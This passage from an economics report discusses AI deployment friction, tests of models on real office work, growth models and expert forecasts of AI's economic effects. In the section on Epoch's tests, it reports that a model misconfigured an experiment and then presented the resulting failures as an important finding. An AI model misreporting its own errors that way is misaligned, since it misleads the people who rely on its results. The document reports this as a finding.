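These conditions slow deployment, but better AI could relax some of them. For example, a system that reliably ignored hidden instructions would need fewer restrictions. The conditions also vary a lot between jobs. Drafting an internal presentation requires no licence and may involve no confidential information, so if AI still doesn't do that work alone, the law doesn't explain why.

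### Amodei's middle position

Amodei says AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which an individual developer can set up easily. Start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies, such as one that sells food. The large company has to satisfy its lawyers and its security and compliance staff, and then its leaders have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce the tool to perhaps 3,000 developers.

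This is better evidence of friction than any comparison with test scores. Both companies can buy the same product, so the model's abilities can't explain why one adopts it later, although a start-up may have more use for it. But the delay is a matter of months. Amodei sells the product and has an interest in describing its spread as fast, and his example covers the decision to adopt it but not the reorganisation that may have to follow.

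Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, support the claim about speed by noting that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. This compares how many people used each technology at all. The slow part of electrification was the growth in how much of each factory ran on electricity, and by that measure AI in offices looks much less exceptional.

Amodei also attributes some of the delay to the models' own limits. He told Patel that their unreliable use of computers, such as clicking through ordinary programs, was one of the things "actually blocking deployment". Scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year.

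The two men disagreed most about learning. Patel had tried for years to make language models pick the best clips from his interviews. He rated the results seven out of ten, and he could not coach a model to improve as he would an employee. He also described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this would be easy to train for, but each laboratory prepares slides differently, and it isn't worth training a model for every small task like this. Amodei replied that coding agents pick up what they need by reading the existing code. Patel thinks code is a special case because it records most of what a newcomer has to know.

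Appel and colleagues reach a similar view from data on how businesses use Anthropic's models. They suggest that complex uses depend on giving a model the right context, and that some firms would need costly work on their data to provide it. A new employee would get the same information by asking colleagues. The problem would be solved if the firm wrote down what its staff know or if the model could find it out for itself, so one can call it either an integration cost or a missing ability.

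### Tests on real office work

The clearest evidence that models lack some abilities comes from tests that remove most of the friction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. Epoch wanted the work done and had no client to reassure, so lawyers or reluctant managers can't explain a failure.

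*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October 2026 met 65% of task requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work than on work that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, and a person who hadn't checked the setup might have published it.

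*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round of tests, which included newer models, and found that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

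AI that meets an average of 82% of a task's requirements cannot necessarily replace 82% of an employee. The unmet requirements may be the hardest, and a person has to find the faults before anyone can fix them. That checking can take more time than the draft saved. The effect on an organisation may therefore be small at 65%, still modest at 82%, and increase suddenly once a task reaches 100%.

Epoch adopted AI for one of its test tasks almost as soon as a model could do it, as Patel would predict. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped chart-making from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. But Epoch is a small organisation of AI specialists, and a bank might have taken a year to do the same.

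Other, older tests also found that models rarely completed whole projects. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that in October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave models 91 tasks based on thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by combining several sources. Such mistakes are harder to notice, so better models don't necessarily reduce the cost of checking.

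When faulty work slips through, someone else has to deal with it. Jones also describes a survey in which 40% of 1,150 American workers had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to redo. The organisations behind the survey estimated the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per person.

Some experienced users are more impressed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes giving Fable 5.2 a single instruction to start a business. The model compared 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments and produced the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. The post calls it "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition deliberately leaves out most jobs, in which computer work is one task among many.

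### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Both explanations predict weak effects today, so more evidence of weak effects will not settle the dispute. A better test would track how quickly firms hand over tasks that models can already do to an employee's standard and at a lower cost, including the cost of checking. If most firms do so within months, the main obstacle was missing ability, and if they take many years, it was friction. Epoch's chart-making is one such case, but a useful study would need hundreds of tasks in ordinary companies.

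Changes over time can also help show whether ability or friction limited a firm's use of AI. If use jumps whenever a better model arrives, with no change in procedures or permissions, the limit was ability. If use rises only after the firm reorganises, while the model stays the same, the limit was friction. The fourfold growth among ChatGPT's existing business customers doesn't distinguish the two, because during those nine months the models improved and the customers also learned to use them.

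Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now combine parts of both views. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. These rejections are evidence of missing ability, and fit Epoch's results better than their claim about organisations.

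They also think forecasters should ask whether a bottleneck can be eased. If clinical trials will delay new medicines however quickly AI discovers them, for example, forecasters should ask whether trials could be made faster. Likewise, a forecast that assumes offices will keep today's approval procedures will underestimate the pace of change if companies find that revising them is worth the trouble.

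New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start, so their results can help show how much those procedures matter. If old habits are the main obstacle, these companies should take customers from established firms while using the same models and far fewer people, but if the obstacle is the models' limitations, they will have to hire much as their competitors do. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning which found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. That supports friction as an explanation, but only if the start-ups can grow without adding the staff they now lack.

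## Economic growth models that include or leave out bottlenecks

Growth models are equations that link a country's output to its workers, machines and technology. Economists have used them to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. The estimates range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to incomes that become infinite before 2060. Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI takes over, how soon firms adopt it, and how much the remaining tasks limit the gains.

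### Acemoglu's multiplication

The low figure comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years:

Productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

The formula follows from a standard result, Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.1% fewer resources.

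Acemoglu took the share of tasks from the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which put about 20% of tasks, weighted by value, within reach of AI. Many of these would cost more to automate than automation would save, so he kept only 23% of them, or 4.6% of the economy. He estimated a 27% saving in labour costs by averaging two experiments, one on professional writing and the other an early version of the call centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. He then lowered the ten-year figure to 0.53%, because both experiments used fairly easy tasks and AI would probably help less with hard ones.

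The 23% is the only explicit friction in the calculation. If firms automated every exposed task, the gain would be 20% × 14.4%, or 2.9%, more than four times the gain with the 23% included.

### Pricing a computer vision system

Acemoglu took the 23% from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images). They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a system would have to be to do it. They used the answers to estimate the cost of building and running such a system, including engineers, training images, computing and maintenance. In their model, a firm automates a task only if the system costs less than the wages it saves. At the prices of the time, that was true for tasks accounting for 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do.

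Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, which a camera and software could do. If the bakery has five bakers who earn $48,000 each, the most it can save is 5 × $48,000 × 6% = $14,400 a year, far less than the cost of developing the system. A supplier that sold the system to a thousand such bakeries could spread that cost across all of them, and their combined savings would be up to $14.4 million a year. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected automation to speed up if the price of computer vision fell quickly or suppliers sold it as a service.

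The modelled firms choose between a system that does the whole task and no system, but partial automation can become profitable sooner. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that for a simple task with two possible answers, a small system replaces 80.4% of the labour and a medium-sized one 91.1%. A firm that cannot justify the medium-sized system may still buy the small one. The 23% estimate could therefore be too low, even for vision.

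The study by Svanberg's team is a less reliable guide to language models, which come already trained. A law firm that wants summaries of contracts doesn't have to collect and label thousands of examples first. It still has to connect the model to its files and check the summaries, but these costs differ from the ones the study estimated and may rule out a different share of tasks.

### The same formula with larger inputs

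The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel answered Acemoglu in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, although one of their two methods used essentially the same formula. (The other compared AI with electricity and computers.)

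A tenfold difference doesn't require an extreme value for any one input. The second column below is an illustration, not Aghion and Bunel's own set of numbers, but its total is close to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Illustrative higher values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Cost saving on each task | 14.4% | 21.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |

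The exposure is three times as high, the share worth automating is about twice as high, and the saving is 1.5 times as high. Someone could defend each change separately without noticing that together they change the conclusion.

Two of Acemoglu's inputs now look dated. His 20% exposure figure is close to what Eloundou and colleagues estimated for a chatbot alone, and less than half their estimate for a chatbot with extra software. Companies have since built much of that software, including the coding agents that developers now use. His 23% figure reflects what it cost in 2023 to build a separate vision system for each task.

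The cost saving is harder to judge. The experiments behind it used early chatbots, so a newer model should save more on a suitable task. But workers in the Danish study saved only about 3% of their time overall, and reviewing AI's work has slowed software teams. Raising all three inputs because the models have improved would ignore this evidence. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. That would fall between the two estimates, but the executives may have meant output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

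Neither version of the formula models when firms will adopt AI, apart from the ten-year limit, and both leave out new products and any effect of AI on research. The formula is an approximation for fairly small changes because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. If AI made some tasks almost free, people would spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the tasks that AI couldn't do would account for more of the economy.

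### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford University, built their model for changes of that size. In it, the economy needs a fixed set of tasks, and people or machines can do each of them. Total output Y depends on the amounts of the individual tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights α show how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, no amount of progress on other tasks can make up for a missing one.

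The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then reduces to:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

Suppose total output Y depends on two tasks through the formula 1/Y = 0.5/A + 0.5/B, where A and B are the units produced of each task. If the economy produces 100 units of each, total output is 100. If machines double the first task to 200 units, total output rises to about 133. If machines make the first task unlimited, 0.5/A falls to zero and total output is 200. The second task is then a weak link, and output can rise further only if the economy produces more of it.

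Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of American output. In the simplified formula, a task's share of spending is also its share of the sum on the right. Free and unlimited software would therefore remove 2% of that sum, and output would rise to 1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02 times its old level, a gain of 2%. (At this elasticity the arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law.) For other elasticities, if s is the share of output that becomes free and unlimited:

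New output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to software, to cognitive work if it makes up a third of output, and to half of the economy.

| Elasticity σ | Software, 2% | Cognitive work, one third | Half of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +700% |

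At an elasticity of one, every entry would be infinite. The elasticity has little effect on the software example but a very large effect on the others. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports, citing a summer 2026 article by Jones, that replacing half of the economy's inputs would raise output by 19%. The formula gives 19% if the elasticity is 0.2, but at 0.5 output would double.

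Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 in March 2026. They rely partly on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ, since they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of national income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, but its price fell even faster, as one would expect if more computing can't easily replace other things in the economy.

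This is reasonable evidence about computers that did a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that can take over tasks people still do. The free software example leaves out the automation of new tasks entirely, because it assumes only an unlimited supply of what software already does. Jones and Tonetti's own history of the American economy suggests that this omission is serious. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks.

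The static example also assumes that the workers AI replaces stay idle. With two equal tasks, unlimited production of the first doubled output from 100 to 200. If the workers who used to do the first task moved to the second and were equally good at it, they would double production of the second task, and output would reach 400.

### Simulating the next decades

In Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Economic growth therefore speeds up, but it does so more slowly because some tasks still need people.

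One run of the model assumes that automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points.

The results of Jones and Tonetti's model have changed with each version. In January 2026, they found that if automation continued as before, output would be 4% higher in 2040 than with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. The 2060 figure was 13% in the March version and is 15% in the slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Results for the faster scenario have changed more. In the March version, annual growth approached 10% by 2040, and income became infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. A later version has growth of 13% by 2040, according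 to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the model.

Jones and Tonetti warned in January that the numbers "will change" and in March that they "may change". The main reason is how they measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. That rate is the most important number in the model. When Jones and Tonetti halved it as a check, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

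The rate also determines whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between automation and research in a number, Φ, which depends on the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × annual automation rate) ÷ 3%

The 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own work, and the 3% is the economy's initial growth. If people always keep some tasks but their share keeps shrinking, growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below one and explodes when it is above one. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of 0.98, and 1.8% gives 1.02. Nobody can measure 70 years of automation precisely enough to tell from the model which outcome to expect.

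If automation continues at its past rate, it makes almost no difference to economic growth over the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. A forecast for 2050 would then depend little on whether machines will ever run a kindergarten. If automation moves at the computer industry's pace, whether people keep that 3% determines whether growth explodes before 2060.

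In the faster scenario, growth is already 4.2% a year when the simulation begins, about twice the real figure, so its dates make more sense as years counted from whenever such rapid progress begins.

None of these delays is strictly deployment friction. Firms in the model switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker, and they pay nothing to connect it, train staff or check its output. A weak link is mostly a task that machines can't yet do cheaply enough. But the past automation rate does include some friction, because Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider how many producers had actually automated a task. The rate therefore covers years when farmers or factory owners could have bought a machine and didn't. A forecaster who thinks AI will spread faster than tractors did should raise the rate, even without expecting better machines.

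*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) treats friction more directly. It separates the tasks that AI can do from those it takes over, and attributes the gap to checking, liability and integration. Adding such a gap to Jones and Tonetti's formula lowers the predicted gain. If AI could do all cognitive work, which makes up a third of the economy, but firms used it for only half of that work, the gain would be 20% instead of 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, and 8% instead of 19% at 0.3. The gain falls by more than half because the tasks that AI could do but firms don't give it become weak links too.

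### GATE's digital workers

Epoch AI, the research group whose staff tested AI models on their own work, describes its economic model in *GATE* (2025). The model starts from computing rather than from the history of automation, and has three parts that feed into one another.

The first part of the model turns investment into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training larger models lets AI do more kinds of task, while running more copies adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. The third part combines AI, human workers and other capital to calculate output. Some of that output goes into more chips and research, and the cycle starts again.

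A simplified example shows why this can lead to very fast growth. Suppose AI and robots could do all work, so that output depended only on the stock of machines. If it took $2 of machines to produce $1 a year, and people invested 40% of output in new machines, they would add 20% to the stock each year. Subtracting the 5% that wears out leaves growth of 15% a year. In today's economy, adding machines soon leaves too few people to operate them. If machines were also the workers, that limit would disappear, and better chips and algorithms would make each new worker cheaper.

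GATE does include several things that slow growth. Building factories and data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly. If the rush doubled the price of machines in the example, growth would fall from 15% to 5%. Users can also make tasks complement one another, add a resource such as land that investment cannot increase, or make investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do.

Users of Epoch's model can also choose what happens to displaced workers. In one setting, workers move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do, and in the other they leave the workforce for good. The real outcome is presumably somewhere in between, since a displaced translator can't become an electrician overnight but may well become one in a few years. Epoch left out intermediate cases to keep the model manageable.

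These frictions concern building machines and moving workers. None of the model's three parts includes a separate cost for fitting AI into a firm, such as connecting it to old software, rewriting procedures, getting legal approval or having someone read its output. In the model, AI can start doing a task once there is enough effective compute for it, so an insurer like the one in the first section's example would skip its loss-making first year.

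How much this omission matters depends on whether integration delays automation or permanently limits it. A uniform five-year delay would shift the whole growth curve. If the economy would otherwise have been growing at 15% a year, output on a given date would be about half as large (1.15⁵ ≈ 2), but growth would eventually be just as fast. The effect would be worse if the human time needed to check each digital worker's output never fell, because every additional digital worker would need more human hours, and human hours cannot grow at 15% a year.

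Epoch acknowledges other simplifications. GATE treats progress in algorithms as a single number and leaves out the supply of data. It does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, and no new tasks appear as old ones are automated. Some omissions make growth too slow, such as leaving out productivity growth from research outside AI. The model also assumes a single planner who chooses investment for the good of everyone. Real investment depends on competing companies that can't be sure of recovering their money, and the model's optional settings capture this only partly.

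Jones and Tonetti criticize GATE more broadly, placing it among models that show explosive growth to be theoretically possible. They say their own work differs by measuring past automation in industry data. This is a fair distinction, although their measurements come from ChatGPT. A historical rate can also mislead if AI is a break with the past. GATE is useful for working out what would follow if enough computing power could automate most work, but its output is weak evidence that this will happen by a particular year.

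### Could AI remove the weak links?

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement over growth largely to weak links, the slow tasks that economists see as serious constraints. The optimists' most direct reply is that AI will automate those tasks too.

The Bayesian Investor post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. It predicts that by about 2030, AI and robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires, including rewiring an old building and negotiating a business deal. A shortage of people would then no longer slow growth, so the elasticity would hardly matter for labour, though energy and other physical limits would still slow growth.

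Jones and Tonetti's equations support the logic of this reply, since growth in their model also explodes once machines do every task. The date remains in dispute. The post relies on benchmarks that show AI completing longer and longer tasks on computers, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. It says that robots' software mostly needs more computing and data, and that their hardware needs ordinary engineering. These claims go well beyond the evidence. Engineers had impressive self-driving cars long before they had reliable ones, and Jones uses the more than twenty years since a 2005 robot car race as his example of how slowly the last bottlenecks are removed.

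History doesn't settle the case against the optimists either. Conversable Economist stresses that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, despite electricity, antibiotics and a 100-million-fold increase in desktop computing power. None of those technologies could learn to do most of the work that remained. If AI can, past growth is a poor guide to its effects. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and also warns that breaking a single link may be enough to cause harm.

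Several models show that bottlenecks alone do not rule out very fast growth. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study machines that improve as they collect data, and find that automation keeps spreading even when tasks are poor substitutes, because machines improve fast enough at the next task in line. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

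In their 2023 review of the debate, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. Jones and Tonetti have since done this calculation, and their result is compatible with both sides of the debate. The most useful thing to measure is therefore how fast AI takes over new tasks.

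### Firms built around AI

A different reply is that AI may not have to fit into existing firms. Factory owners got the most from electric motors when they arranged the whole building around the motors, and a new company could similarly be organized around AI. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper dated 31 October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model how such companies could compete with firms that employ people.

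In their model, a firm's output depends on two abilities, competence and coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how well a firm copes with growth. In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, so one weak skill lowers it sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5.

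This explains how a team of people can beat an AI system that outperforms each of them individually. An AI with a score of 3 in both skills is more competent than any of these workers alone, but less competent than the team. Adding more copies of the AI doesn't make up for its weaknesses, because every copy shares them.

Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully become. More workers can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand over work. In the example, the size at which output per worker peaks is:

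Best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, so the best firm size is six. At 0.95 it would be 34, and at 0.99 it would be 174. At 1 or above there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. People in the example can't reach that level because they have limited attention and their own careers to consider. Copies of an AI model might, because they can share all their information about a task and pursue the same goal.

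Imas and colleagues use the example to compare two ways people could lose their jobs. In the first, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators and its skills improve. As its skill scores rise from 3 to about 3.3, firms that employ both people and AI gradually replace their human specialists, from 4.58 to none. In the second, the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination improves. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until its coordination score reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and all twelve lose their jobs at once.

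In the sudden case, the old firm closes and customers buy from a new one, which avoids much of the friction inside existing offices. Nobody has to persuade reluctant staff to use a new tool or redesign a department around it.

An AI-only firm in the model is still limited by its weakest skill, and it needs coordination that current systems seem to lack. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information or checked their work badly. They also report an estimate by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that most of the progress came from individual agents working for longer.

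The drop from twelve jobs to none also results partly from the example's assumptions. Its specialists are equally good and would accept the same minimum wage, and their firms face the same price, so the firms all fail together. Real firms differ in costs and customers and would fail over a longer period. The model also measures progress by AI's abilities rather than by years. It assumes that a new firm can enter any market where it would break even, but an AI-only radiology practice would still need someone to insure it and a public insurer willing to pay it. Imas and colleagues say repeatedly that their scenarios are not forecasts.

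Even so, the model gives a reason not to read too much into stable employment figures. In the gradual case, employment falls as AI improves, so a forecaster could extrapolate the decline. In the sudden case, employment stays the same until AI-only firms become cheaper, so a forecaster who watched only employment would have no warning. The costs of the first AI-only firms would be a better signal.

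## What surveys and scenarios predicted for growth and AI revenue

Growth models derive AI's effects from assumptions about tasks and costs, while surveys ask people for forecasts directly. A single survey question about growth combines a forecast of AI's capabilities with a forecast of how they will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for these two forecasts separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

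### Capable AI and ordinary growth

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer it.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

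Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, which is a much stricter test than a benchmark score. A model that needs somebody to read every draft would probably fail it, so the scenarios already exclude some of the checking costs that limit today's systems.

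Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast growth in gross domestic product (GDP) twice, first taking everything into account and then assuming that a given scenario had come true (a conditional forecast).

On average, economists gave the slow-progress scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Although they thought moderate or rapid progress 61% likely, their median forecast of American growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% average of the previous five years.

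| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists were not contradicting themselves. Their median forecasts for the years to 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives almost exactly their overall forecast:

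0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The overall figure is low because economists expect growth to differ so little between the scenarios. Still, a difference of one point would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 on the rapid path than on the expected one. Economists also thought that with rapid progress the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and that AI would cause roughly half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs. But 3.5% growth is far below the 10% that Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation approaches by 2040.

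The economists also forecast adoption. Starting from an estimate that people used generative AI in 3.35% of work hours in 2024, they expected 10% in 2030. They expected only 24% even if progress is so rapid that AI can by then do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people. For 2050 they expected 40%, or 62% in the rapid scenario. The 2050 figures are hard to interpret, because when AI does a whole job alone, there are no human work hours in which to use it.

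### The reasons economists gave

In written explanations of why powerful AI would bring only modest growth, surveyed economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion. Many pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, lists two other common themes. One was trouble that has little to do with AI, such as an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars. The other was the time it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories.

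An ageing population can explain why growth might stay near 2.5%, but not why rapid AI progress would add so little to it, since the population ages in every scenario. The small effect has to be explained by slow diffusion and construction. Construction is a constraint even if AI is cheap, because a shortage of chips limits how many copies can run. The argument that AI will spread slowly because past technologies did is weaker, since factory owners had to redesign their buildings themselves, while the AI in the rapid scenario could presumably do much of the redesign.

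Respondents who expected the fastest growth wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. They disagreed with other respondents about what AI would be used for, and the history of adoption lags provides little evidence on that question.

Karger and colleagues mention that respondents may have stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions. They also compared their results with those of another expert panel from February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

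### Disagreement about effects

Cunningham had earlier concluded that people who disagree about AI's economic future mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling the economists' forecasts, including their stated uncertainty ranges, and splitting the total variance into four parts. These are the results for growth to 2030.

| Source of variance | Share |
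|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure, rather than from disagreement among them. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens to the economy at a given level of AI capability.

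By a rough calculation, economists' disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress explains little of the spread in their growth forecasts. A quarter of them put that chance at 20% or more, and another quarter put it below 7%. In the median forecasts, rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of the overall forecasts spanned a full point, from 2% to 3%.

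The same calculation shows how much the result depends on who answered. The Bayesian Investor post forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. For someone who thinks rapid progress would mean 30% growth within the forecast period, the same difference in probability would change the forecast by more than three and a half points, and the arrival of capable AI would matter more than almost anything else. Even if Karger and colleagues are right about economists, Cunningham could still be right about the argument between economists and AI optimists. Karger and colleagues' sample was also self-selected, since only about 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey.

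Economists' growth forecasts within each scenario also differ because they disagree about immigration and trade. The middle half of the forecasts spans 0.7 percentage points if AI progress is slow (1.5% to 2.2%) and 1.6 points if it is rapid (2.9% to 4.5%). The 0.9-point difference is a better indication of how much they disagree about AI's effects than the full 1.6 points. Some of that difference may still come from economists picturing different systems, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit and covers research, software and robots together.

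### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The growth forecasts can't be checked before 2030, but some forecasts of AI revenue already can. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of that year. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

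| Measure | Value given or known early in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
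| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

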